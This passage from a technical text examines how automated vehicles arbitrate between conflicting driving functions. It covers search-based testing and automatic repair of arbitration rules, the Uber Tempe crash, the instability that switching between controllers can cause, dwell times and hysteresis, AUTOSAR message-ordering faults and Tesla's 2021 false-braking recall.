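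Suppliers can also write guarantees that allow for arbitration. The braking function above could guarantee a stop within 35 metres from 20 metres per second, provided that the car starts braking within 0.3 seconds of the command and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared or harder. Engineers can check whether an arbiter meets that condition, and formal proofs about whole vehicles rely on such conditions. With this guarantee, the car must leave a larger gap or drive more slowly.

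### Searching for failures in two industrial systems

Designers can write arbitration rules for the conflicts they foresee. To find conflicts that designers had missed, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, examined two systems from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. Both systems contain the same four functions:

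- Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.
- Traffic-sign recognition makes the car obey signs and signals.
- Pedestrian protection brakes for people in front of the car.
- Emergency braking brakes for other objects.

All four can command the brakes and the throttle, and the first two can also steer. Once a danger has passed, pedestrian protection and emergency braking accelerate the car back to its earlier speed, which could cause a conflict even after a successful stop. Suppose a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour brakes for a pedestrian just as it enters a 30 zone. Once she is clear of the road, pedestrian protection commands a return to 60 while traffic-sign recognition commands 30.

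There were two systems because IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules for the arbiter. Some conflicts are easy to settle. If cruise control calls for acceleration and pedestrian protection calls for braking, the car should brake. Conflicts are harder to settle at a traffic light about to turn red, where cruise control may accelerate to follow a car driving through while traffic-sign recognition brakes. The engineers may want the car to brake only if it can stop safely, which depends on its speed and position, the distance to the car behind, the road layout and the weather.

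The researchers tested models of both systems in a simulator, at a stage before engineers design the final software. Each test set the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the location of one traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. A test counted as an interaction failure if the car broke a safety requirement with all four functions running but met it in the same test with only the responsible function running. Passing the second run showed that the function could meet the requirement when nothing overrode it.

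The search tried to produce such a failure for every pairing of a branch in the arbiter's rules with a safety requirement. It used what the researchers call hybrid test objectives, which combine three measures:

1. How close the test comes to activating the branch.
2. How close the arbiter comes to an unsafe override, which means braking less or accelerating more than the responsible function requested.
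3. How close the car comes to breaking the requirement, for example by the distance between it and the pedestrian.

Together these give a score between 0 and 3. A score above 2 means the test hasn't activated the branch. Between 1 and 2, the branch is active but no unsafe override has occurred. Between 0 and 1, the arbiter has overridden the function but the car still meets the requirement, and at 0 the car has violated it. The search can therefore distinguish a near miss from a test that was never likely to fail.

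The algorithm, FITEST, improves its tests over many generations. It simulates a varied first set and, for each goal it hasn't reached, keeps the test that came closest. It then mixes the values of pairs of these tests, adds small random changes and simulates the results. A single simulation can take a few minutes, so the algorithm keeps as few tests as possible. The established algorithm it is based on took more than 24 hours to run ten generations of 50 tests.

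The researchers compared the hybrid objectives with two simpler ones, running each search 20 times for 12 hours on each system.

| What the search aimed for | Failures found, first system | Failures found, second system |
|---|---|---|
| Activating every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Activating branches and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these and unsafe overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

These figures are averages per run. All three searches activated every branch of the arbiter's rules in both systems, so an engineer who had tested each rule at least once could still have missed most of the failures. Whether a rule causes harm depends on the car's speed and surroundings at the time, and a single test covers only one combination of these.

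The researchers then showed IEE's engineers four failures chosen at random. For each one, the engineers watched a video of the complete system and another of the responsible function driving alone. They agreed that all four failures came from interactions, said they hadn't known about them, and identified changes to the rules that would prevent them.

The averages count failing tests, and one faulty rule may cause several failures. They also don't measure how often such failures would happen on a road, because the search deliberately looks for them. No test included a vehicle behind the car, and the measure of unsafe overrides treats harder braking as safer, so the search would miss an arbiter that causes a rear-end collision by braking too hard.

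### Repairing the rules automatically

Once engineers know about a failure, they still have to change the rules without causing another one. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, developed a program called ARIEL to do this. They tested it on two industrial systems with the same four kinds of function and 204 arbitration rules each. A simplified extract shows how the rules work. At each time step, the arbiter goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies:

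1. If a collision with a nearby pedestrian is likely, use pedestrian protection.
2. If a collision with another object is likely, use emergency braking.
3. If the car is slower than the car ahead, use cruise control.
4. If the car is above the speed limit and near the sign, use traffic-sign recognition.
5. If there is a stop sign, use traffic-sign recognition.

When the car follows a faster one towards a sign that limits the speed to 50, rule 3 applies at every step. The arbiter therefore never reaches rule 4, and the car passes the sign too fast. ARIEL repaired this failure by swapping rules 3 and 4 and making the speed-limit rule apply further from the sign, so that the car has time to slow down.

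ARIEL first runs all the tests and records which rule was in force when each failure occurred. It rates the rules involved in severe failures, such as a high-speed collision, as most likely to be at fault. It then picks a rule that is likely to be at fault and changes a threshold, reverses a comparison, alters a calculation or moves the rule up or down the list. After running the tests again, it keeps the new version unless a stored version is better overall. A version that fixes only one failure can therefore be the starting point for a complete repair.

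The first system failed four of its nine tests, and the second failed two of its seven. ARIEL found rules that passed every test in all 20 runs on each system, taking an average of 5 hours for the first and 11 for the second. A random search that could make several changes at once repaired the first system in 12 of 20 runs and the second in 5, with a limit of 16 hours. A random search limited to one change never repaired either system completely. Neither did a standard genetic method, which develops a group of candidates at a time and was too slow to complete more than two rounds.

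When the company's lead engineers first saw the failures, they mostly suggested adding new rules. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they agreed that changing existing rules was better where possible, because long lists are hard to maintain and new rules can introduce new faults. They found the repairs understandable and said they could not have worked them out by hand. But ARIEL can't add rules, so engineers still have to deal with failures caused by a missing rule.

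The same tests were used to guide each repair and to judge whether it had succeeded. Passing nine tests is weak evidence about other situations. In the simplified extract, cruise control still ranks above the stop-sign rule after the swap, so a car following a faster one could drive past a stop sign. The full set of 204 rules may prevent this, but a speed-limit test would not reveal the problem.

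More recent repair work has turned to the driving strategy. *FixDrive* (2025) uses an AI model that interprets images and text to revise a self-driving system's behaviour after the system breaks a traffic rule. Its tests covered Chinese rules on traffic lights, speed limits, bad weather and traffic jams. A better strategy may prevent some conflicts between functions, but it doesn't correct an arbiter that overrides the wrong one.

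### Relaxing requirements instead of overriding a function

ARIEL's repaired rules still select one function and override the rest. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* describes a method that instead lets each function meet a slightly weaker version of its requirement while the conflict lasts.

Designers write the requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time, such as "the drone stays above 5 metres for the next 2 seconds". The logic also gives the margin by which the drone meets or breaks the requirement. If the drone's altitude is 6 metres now, 3 metres after one second and 5.5 metres after two, the margin is −2, because its lowest altitude is 2 metres below the required 5. Designers can relax the requirement by lowering the minimum altitude or shortening the period, and they set a limit on how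 far each may change.

When two functions conflict, the program uses a model of how the vehicle moves to search for actions over the next few time steps that satisfy both functions' requirements, relaxing those requirements as little as possible in total. It does this with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

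The grip example shows what the smallest relaxation can mean for a car. If the arbiter wants to lose as little as possible from the requested 7 of braking and 5 of steering, the best solution within the limit is 6 of braking and the full 5 of steering, a total loss of 1. Full braking would cost 1.6 of steering. But if designers count each unit of lost braking twice, the best solution becomes almost 7 of braking and 3.5 of steering. As with vote weights, a number that belongs to neither function determines the manoeuvre. (The program would also have to approximate the circular grip limit with straight lines, because it accepts only linear constraints.)

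The researchers tested the method on simulated drones. In one set of scenarios, a drone was delivering an organ for transplant when its battery ran low, so the delivery function required it to keep flying while the safety function required it to land. The program could lower the battery level that triggered a landing from 40% to 20%, but it couldn't relax the delivery deadline. In the other set, a drone had to avoid both a pursuing drone and the edge of its permitted area. Each set had 25 scenarios, and the researchers ran every scenario with the new method and with fixed priorities.

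On average, the new method met the two functions' requirements, taken together, better than fixed priorities did, but it did not always keep them within their permitted limits. Some drones reached positions where no allowed relaxation could resolve the conflict, and the program then had to choose one function over the other. In the worst case, the margin for staying away from the edge was −22, compared with −46 when fixed priorities favoured the other function.

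The researchers therefore rejected their hypothesis that the method would give a stronger guarantee that the minimum requirements would be met. They suggest that fixed priorities may suit critical functions such as emergency braking better, because even a small loss of performance may be unacceptable. Speed is another obstacle to using the method in cars. Each calculation took about 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for a drone controller that updated every half second, but a car at 25 metres per second would travel about 7 metres during one calculation.

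### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash.

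The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but it repeatedly changed its classification of her. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as stationary until it had tracked her again under the new classification. It then assumed that anything it had classified as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

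| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
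| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Uber had also restricted emergency braking. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which allowed time for it to check the danger and look for another path, or for the operator to take over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually.

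The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within those limits. The design then relied on the operator, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and did not look up until about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres per hour.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, with functions for avoiding or softening collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Streetsblog, Uber said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber's system could not, at the time, be built on top of Volvo's braking system.

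The NTSB found that switching off the Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection. It also found that barring emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to guard against inattention.

The recorded facts support treating the crash as a failure of conditional guarantees, although this interpretation goes beyond those findings. It is reasonable for a classifier to revise its answer as new data arrive and for a prediction program to treat vehicles differently from bicycles. Together, these behaviours repeatedly discarded the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road, so even a more accurate classification could make the next prediction worse. The misclassification was still a functional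 insufficiency, so the crash isn't a pure example of good components combining badly.

The timing suggests that the predictions affected whether the car could stop more than the one-second delay did. At 20 metres per second, close to the car's speed, braking within Uber's limits takes about 42 metres to stop the car. The car would therefore have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her, when the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

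The braking restrictions mainly affected the speed of the impact. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 24 metres away. If it had braked at a full 7 metres per second squared from then on, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 29 kilometres per hour. If braking had started then but built up only as fast as Uber allowed, the speed would have been about 57 kilometres per hour, so removing only the delay before braking would have helped little.

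The delay applied only when avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software was allowed to use. If nothing else changed, the car would be closer a second later and need to brake even harder. Braking after the delay could therefore prevent a collision only if the pedestrian's movement or the software's estimate had changed.

Each of the three safeguards depended on a condition that the rest of the design did not ensure, and none of these conditions was met on the night of the crash. The Volvo's emergency braking had to be switched on, Uber's software had to recognise the danger early enough to avoid the collision within its limits, and the operator had to be watching the road.

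Uber later enabled the Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, let its own software brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and changed how the software used tracking history. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The car would then have been about 80 metres away, with enough room to stop even under the old braking limits. Because the Volvo's system and Uber's software could now both command the brakes, the design also needed a rule for resolving conflicting commands.

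## Effects of switching and timing

When two programs can command the same brakes or steering, control may pass back and forth between them, and each starts from the position, speed and heading that the other left. An arbiter can therefore choose a sound program every time and still make the car swerve or brake badly. The risk depends largely on how often the arbiter switches programs and how old its data are.

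### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

A steering controller is stable if it brings the car back towards its intended path after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can still produce unstable steering. *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998) gives an example with two numbers, x and y, that should both return to zero. For a car, x could be the distance from the middle of the lane and y the angle to it.

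Controller 1 makes the numbers change at these rates:

dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −100x − y

Controller 2 makes them change at these:

dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −10x − y

In matrix form, these are A₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]].

Under either controller alone, the point (x, y) spirals in towards zero. Each turn takes 2π/√1000, or about 0.2 units of time, and shrinks the error by about 18%.

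The two spirals are long and narrow, and they point in different directions. Controller 1 lets y grow to about three times the starting value of x before bringing it back, while controller 2 does the same with x. If the arbiter switches at each quarter turn, it can use each controller only while the error is growing. The table gives the size of the error, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

| Quarter turns | Controller 1 alone | Switching, starting with controller 1 | Switching, starting with controller 2 |
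|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 27 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 82 | 0.0082 |

With the bad order, the error grows about threefold each quarter turn and 82-fold in a full turn. The opposite order, with the same controllers and number of switches, reduces the error to less than 1% of its starting value.

This example is mathematical, not a measurement of a car. Its numbers were chosen to make the effect as clear as possible, and two controllers designed for the same vehicle would probably be more alike. But it shows that proving each of a car's controllers stable separately does not prove that the car is stable.

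Proving that every fixed mixture of the two controllers is stable would not help either. If the arbiter always applied half of each controller's command, the rates would be −x + 55y and −55x − y, and the error would spiral smoothly to zero. Any other fixed proportion is also stable, so the error can grow only if the proportion changes over time.

Testing a few regular switching patterns may also miss instability. For systems with two variables, like Branicky's, engineers need to check only constant choices and simple repeating patterns, because the worst pattern is always one of these. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system that is stable under every repeating pattern but unstable under some non-repeating ones. Its worst patterns combine two rhythms whose frequencies have an irrational ratio, so they never repeat exactly.

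Engineers can still prove that a given pair of controllers is stable under a given switching rule. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, analysed a type of aircraft control system that switches between following a command and holding the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) at a fixed value. Engineers had previously tested the stability of such systems only by extensive simulation. Branicky proved stability for a realistic set of cases, using the equations of both controllers and the switching rule.

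### Minimum times between switches

The standard remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the arbiter must keep each controller in charge. In Branicky's example, a switch can increase the error by at most a factor of √10, or about 3.2, because each spiral is stretched by that factor, but the error also shrinks by a factor of eᵗ over a time t. If every controller stays in charge for longer than ln √10, or about 1.15 units of time, the error always shrinks by more than switching can increase it.

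That limit is nearly exact. If the arbiter switches every 23 quarter turns, or 1.14 units, the error can still grow by about 1% per switch. At 25 quarter turns, or 1.24 units, the error shrinks by about 9%.

The required dwell time depends on the controllers, so designers can't choose one value that suits every car. If the time unit in the example is a second, the dwell time is 1.15 seconds, but it would be 11.5 seconds if both controllers responded ten times more slowly.

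Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that a linear system doesn't need the full wait every time. It is enough if the number of switches N in any period of length T satisfies

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where τ is a sufficiently long average dwell time and N₀ allows for an occasional burst of quick switches. The arbiter can then respond quickly to a few events in a row, provided it switches rarely enough over longer periods.

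This guarantee means only that the error eventually returns to zero, and a car can leave its lane before then. Three quick switches at the wrong moments are enough to produce the 82-fold growth in the table. That would turn an error of 2 centimetres into one of 1.6 metres, and the car could hit a cyclist in the next lane before the error shrank.

A compulsory wait also has risks. If the arbiter has just selected a channel and that channel then stops detecting a pedestrian, a dwell time of 1.15 seconds at 25 metres per second means the car travels another 29 metres under the wrong program. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems, forcing a controller to stay in charge can let the state grow without limit before the wait is over. For a car, whose tyres behave nonlinearly near the limit of their grip, the equivalent is a skid. The Safety Shell exempts safety switches from its 2-second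 wait, which avoids this danger but leaves those switches without the protection of a dwell time.

The arbiter could switch according to the car's state instead of a clock. In *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1993) assigns each controller a measure of error that never rises while that controller is in charge. The system stays stable if, every time the arbiter returns to a controller, that controller's measure is lower than when the arbiter last switched away from it. For controller 1 in the example, a suitable measure is 10x² + y². In the bad order, this measure is about 9 when the arbiter switches away from controller 1 and about 820 when it switches back, so enforcing the condition would prevent the switch back. But to find such measures, designers need equations for every controller, which they rarely have for a learned planner.

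### Near-ties and the cost of a margin

Many arbiters choose the plan with the best score, so they can switch far too often when scores are nearly tied. Suppose one plan passes 2 metres to the left of an obstacle and scores 0.900, while another passes 2 metres to the right and scores 0.899. If noise raises the second score by just 0.002, the target path jumps 4 metres sideways, because the arbiter has no plan between the two to select.

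If two channels have equal average scores with independent noise, each comparison is equally likely to favour either one. The winner then differs from the previous one half the time, so an arbiter that compares the channels ten times a second switches control about five times a second.

Hysteresis makes these swaps much rarer. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the challenger must lead by three standard deviations of the score difference, it does so in only 0.135% of comparisons, or about once every 74 seconds. The same margin also delays switches that the car needs, as the table shows.

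| Required lead, in standard deviations | Average time between needless swaps | Average wait if the challenger is really better by 1 standard deviation | Average wait if it is really better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 s | 0.12 s | 0.10 s |
| 1 | 0.63 s | 0.20 s | 0.12 s |
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.63 s | 0.20 s |
| 3 | 74 s | 4.4 s | 0.63 s |

A vehicle moving at 25 metres per second travels 110 metres during a 4.4-second wait. The delay mainly affects challengers that are only modestly better than the current plan. A challenger that is better by five standard deviations, perhaps because the current plan now leads towards a pedestrian, exceeds the three-standard-deviation margin at the first comparison 98% of the time.

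Successive comparisons of real scores aren't independent, because a reflection on a wet road may distort one channel's score for a whole second. The arbiter would then swap channels less often than in the table, but a long-lasting error could exceed the margin and keep the wrong channel in control. Designers therefore have to measure how long errors last as well as how large they are.

Rapid swapping can be stable. In Branicky's example, an arbiter that alternated evenly between the controllers many times within each quarter turn would produce nearly the same motion as the half-and-half mixture, which is stable. But rapidly swapping between the two plans for passing an obstacle is as dangerous as averaging their paths.

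Hespanha and Morse connected hysteresis to the average dwell time. In their scheme, each candidate controller corresponds to a model of the machine, and its score is the sum of that model's squared prediction errors, with old errors fading at a rate set by λ. A small constant keeps the score above zero. Low scores are better, and the arbiter switches only when the current score is at least 1 + h times the lowest. With m candidates, the average dwell time is then at least

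τ = ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

With h = 0.5, λ = 0.05 per second and two candidate controllers, this gives about 2.0 seconds. A third candidate reduces it to 1.35 seconds, so adding a controller weakens the guarantee even if the arbiter never selects that controller. Designers can compensate with a larger margin or slower fading, but both make the arbiter slower to abandon a controller that has stopped working well.

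The proof allows for noise and disturbances of limited size. It assumes that the machine is linear and matches one of the candidate models. That is plausible for holding a steady speed under an unknown load, but the proof doesn't cover a choice between two routes around a pedestrian.

### Handing over to a program that was idle

Even a single, well-timed switch can go wrong if the new program isn't ready. While one program drives, the others usually keep computing, and they may plan from a state the car never reached.

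Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Channel 2 plans to brake at 3 metres per second squared and stop after 66.7 metres, but channel 1 is in control and keeps the speed constant. One second later the arbiter switches to channel 2. Under channel 2's plan, the car would have slowed to 17 metres per second, but it is still travelling at 20 and has 46.7 metres left. It must now brake at 4.3 metres per second squared to stop at the same point. If channel 2 resumes its old plan, the speed controller starts with an error of 3 metres per second and may brake abruptly to remove it.

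Idle channels can avoid this by making a new plan each cycle from the car's measured position and speed. They also need to track which manoeuvre the car is performing. Otherwise, a planner that registers its lane change as under way when the car has never left its lane may apply its commitment condition, which is easier to meet than the condition for starting a lane change.

Controllers with a memory can cause a different problem. Many steering and speed controllers add up the error over time and apply a correction in proportion to the total, which lets them cancel a steady disturbance such as a crosswind. If such a controller is disconnected, its corrections have no effect, so the error persists and the total keeps growing, which control engineers call windup.

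For example, suppose channel 1 keeps the car 0.4 metres right of the lane's centre for 20 seconds to leave room for oncoming lorries. Channel 2 aims for the centre and accumulates 0.4 × 20 = 8 metre-seconds of error. If its controller turns the front wheels by 0.1 degrees for each metre-second, it turns them an extra 0.8 degrees to the left as soon as it takes over. At 20 metres per second, in a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, that produces a sideways acceleration of about 2 metres per second squared. The car would move about a metre to the left, towards the lorries, in the first second. Testing each controller alone would not reveal this problem.

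Engineers can freeze or reset the total while a controller is idle. They can also keep adjusting it so that the idle controller's output matches the command the car is following, which makes the handover smooth. Hespanha and Morse's design avoids separate totals. Its candidate controllers share one internal state, and each specifies only how fast the command should change. A single component downstream of the switch adds up these changes, so when the arbiter switches, the command continues from its current value and only its rate of change jumps.

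This is hard to arrange when different suppliers have built the channels, and the shared component adds another part whose failure would affect every channel. A smooth start is also wrong for some handovers. If braking could build up by only 10 metres per second squared each second, a car initially moving at 20 metres per second would take 0.8 seconds to reach emergency braking of 8 metres per second squared, and would travel about 15 metres in that time. Designers therefore need one handover rule for comfort and another for emergencies, and the arbiter has to select the right one.

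### Messages that arrive in a different order

The discussion so far has assumed that the arbiter's information about its options is correct and current. In a real car, that information arrives as messages from programs that run at the same time, often on different processors, and each message describes a slightly different moment.

The Adaptive Platform, a car software standard from the AUTOSAR consortium, is meant for tasks that need a lot of computing power, such as automated driving. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) identifies several reasons why programs on this platform can give different results from the same inputs. A component may run several threads (sequences of instructions that share memory), and the operating system decides which goes first. If two components send requests to a third, the standard doesn't specify which request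 must be processed first. It also doesn't require messages to arrive in the order in which they were sent, and delivery times are unpredictable.

For example, suppose a stored number starts at 0, and a program sends requests to set it to 1, add 2 and read the result. A reader would expect 3, but if the requests can run in any order, the result may be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Menard and colleagues give a similar program that can print four different results. An arbiter's behaviour is uncertain in the same way if one channel sends "path clear" and another sends "pedestrian ahead" at almost the same time, and the arbiter acts on whichever message it processed last.

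They then tested a brake assistant that AUTOSAR provides as a demonstration. It isn't meant for real cars, but it has a realistic structure. A camera component sends a video frame about every 50 milliseconds, and the frame passes through four more components:

- Video Adapter receives the frame.
- Preprocessing marks the car's lane in it.
- Computer Vision uses the frame and the lane information to find vehicles and estimate their distance.
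- EBA decides whether to brake.

Each component runs every 50 milliseconds and reads a buffer that holds only one item. If the buffer is empty, the component does nothing until its next run. If a new item arrives before the component has read the old one, the old one is lost.

A small delay can cause a component to miss a frame. Suppose frames normally arrive at 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds, and the next component wakes at 1, 51 and 101. If the second frame is 2 milliseconds late, it arrives at 52, after the component has checked for it, and the third frame overwrites it at 100, before the component wakes again. If the component woke 25 milliseconds after each frame was due, it would still read the late frame.

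Computer Vision can also combine a frame with lane markings from a different frame. On a bend, the vehicle ahead could then appear to be outside the car's lane, and the assistant might not brake for it.

Menard and colleagues ran the assistant 20 times on 100,000 frames and counted lost inputs and mismatches. The error rate averaged 5.60%, but ranged from 0.018% in the best run to 22.25% in the worst. At 20 frames a second, the best run had one error in nearly five minutes and the worst had more than four a second. The place where most errors occurred also changed between runs. The errors appeared to depend mainly on how the components' wake-up times lined up, which was determined by exactly when each had started and was difficult to control.

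The code and hardware were the same in every run, but the number of lost frames depended on when the system was started. A test engineer could have driven for an hour after one start and concluded that the system almost never lost a frame, though the same car could have lost several every second after the next start.

### A repeatable version and its cost

The team's solution uses components called reactors, which attach a time to every message and process messages in the order of those times. When a component receives a message marked with time t, it waits until

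t + D + L + E

before using it. Here D is the deadline by which the sender must have sent the message, L is the longest time the network may take, and E is the largest difference between the two computers' clocks. If all these limits hold, no earlier message can still be on its way, so the processing order no longer depends on chance.

Computer Vision now accepts a frame and lane information only if they have the same timestamp. If one is missing, it reports an error instead of using old data. With this change, the brake assistant ran correctly and repeatably on the same hardware.

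Waiting for the worst case adds delay. The researchers set deadlines of 5 milliseconds for Video Adapter, 25 for Preprocessing, 25 for Computer Vision and 5 for EBA, and allowed 5 milliseconds for each of the three messages between these components. A braking decision therefore comes about 75 milliseconds after a frame arrives, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 1.9 metres. The original version could take longer after an unlucky start, because a frame could wait almost 50 milliseconds at each of four components. But its delay varied, and the maximum was harder to determine from the design.

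The deadlines were estimates, not measured worst cases. If a component misses its deadline, the system reports the violation. Designers can set short deadlines on purpose, accepting occasional errors in return for faster decisions. They can then see how many errors they are accepting for a given gain in speed, which they could not see in the original version.

Repeatable processing guarantees that the same frames with the same times produce the same decision. It doesn't make the whole drive repeatable, because the camera's timing still varies and Video Adapter marks each frame with the time it arrives. An engineer can replay a recorded fault, but a wrong decision will also repeat every time, given the same input.

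The brake assistant is a single channel without an arbiter, but an arbiter that compares two channels has the same problem as Computer Vision, because it needs two inputs that describe the same moment. Suppose a car is approaching at a relative speed of 40 metres per second, and one channel's data are 100 milliseconds older than the other's. The positions the two channels report for the car will differ by 4 metres even if both measured it perfectly, and the arbiter may treat this as a disagreement and switch. It could wait for the slower channel, but that would delay every decision, and processor load can make the delay longest in a crowded street, where there is most to compute.

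Deciding which of two signals came first is difficult even in electronics, where a device that does this is called an arbiter. Branicky's 1995 thesis includes a proof that no device whose internal state and output change smoothly can always decide correctly, although a model that allows sudden jumps can. As with the car at the yellow light, the difficult cases are those that are almost exactly tied.

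### Blending commands under noise, delay and missing data

If switching causes jumps, an arbiter could blend the programs' commands instead. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, tested such an arbiter in ROS 2, a widely used software framework that passes messages between a robot's modules. They tested it on one task, overtaking a slower car, in a simulator for small racing cars.

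The car has two controllers. Pure Pursuit follows a precomputed racing line, while Gap Follow steers towards free space in the lidar scan. Thirty times a second, the arbiter computes

command = (1 − α) × Pure Pursuit + α × Gap Follow

A small neural network chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network by trial and error, rewarding progress and penalising collisions, small gaps and sudden changes in α. They also smoothed α over time and allowed blending only when another car was in the way. A separate check stops the car if an obstacle is too close or the data are too old.

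Smoothing, like hysteresis, delays the arbiter's response. If each new value of α counts for 20% and the running average for 80%, the arbiter needs 11 steps, or 0.37 seconds, to complete 90% of a sudden change. Like averaging, blending can also make a turn too small, since half of a 12-degree turn may not be enough to miss the car ahead.

For comparison, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel built a planner that simulates up to 17 steering angles over eight steps of 0.1 seconds and picks the best one. Each system first drove ten heats with normal sensor data.

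| | Blending arbiter | Simulating planner |
|---|---|---|
| Successful overtakes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Average computing time per step | 31.95 ms | 24.15 ms |
| Longest computing time | 47.12 ms | 61.83 ms |

At 30 commands a second, each step should take no more than 33.3 milliseconds. Both systems were within that limit on average but exceeded it at their slowest. The planner was faster on average but slower in its worst case, so comparing only the averages would have led to the wrong choice for a manoeuvre that depends on a quick reaction.

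The researchers then degraded the lidar data. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, delayed every scan by 200 milliseconds, and dropped 30% of scans, replacing each with the previous scan. In some tests, they also altered 20% or 40% of scans so that part of the forward view showed obstacles 10 centimetres away. They ran 30 heats for each setting.

As false obstacles became more common, the blending arbiter's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the planner's. The planner mostly ran out of time or came too close to the other car. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel suggest that false readings made the road ahead look blocked, and that delayed and repeated scans kept the planner cautious for several steps. The arbiter was probably less sensitive to isolated errors because it uses a summary of the space ahead instead of checking every beam along each path.

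The study doesn't show that blending is better than switching, because it never tested an arbiter that switched between the same two controllers. The researchers also didn't remove the smoothing, the restriction on when to blend or the emergency stop one at a time, so the source of the advantage is unclear. Branicky's example is another reason for caution, because although every fixed blend of his two controllers is stable, an arbiter that changes α can still reproduce the unstable switching pattern.

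The repeated scans point to a weakness that also matters for full-sized cars. If a scan is missing and another component resends the old one, a program that checks only how long ago the last message arrived won't detect that the data is at least 200 milliseconds old. To detect this, the arbiter needs the time at which the sensor took the measurement.

### Tesla's October 2021 recall

Broadly similar timing problems have affected cars on public roads. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with NHTSA, covers 11,728 cars that could brake suddenly for no reason. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of customers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) driver-assistance software. The next morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings and false emergency braking.

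According to the filing, the update introduced a communication fault between two onboard chips. In Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, one chip goes into a low-power sleep. When the car woke from either mode, the chips could lose their connection. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than expected. If other vehicles were nearby, this could produce negative velocities for detected objects, which could trigger a warning or emergency braking.

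The filing doesn't explain how inconsistent processing led to negative velocities, but the program may have processed frames in the wrong order. If a vehicle ahead is 30 metres away in one frame and 30.5 metres away 50 milliseconds later, it is pulling away at 10 metres per second. A program that processed those frames in reverse would calculate that the gap was closing at 10 metres per second and would reach zero in about 3 seconds. The detections in both frames would be correct, and emergency braking would be a reasonable response to the calculated velocity.

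Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. That number doesn't measure how often the cars braked wrongly, because some drivers may not have reported it and the fault appeared only after a particular sequence of events. A car that hadn't just woken from one of the two modes would not have shown the fault on a test drive.

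By the evening of 24 October, Tesla's engineers had found the cause and could reproduce the fault every time, though it would have looked random to the drivers. As with the brake assistant's start-up times, the fault depended partly on what the computers had done before the drive began, which a description of the road and traffic would not include.

Tesla began installing a corrected version the next day. Until then, it stopped the update on cars that hadn't installed it and returned some of the others to earlier software. It also switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. This ended the false braking but left those drivers without automatic braking for real obstacles.

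## What can be proved about an arbitrated system

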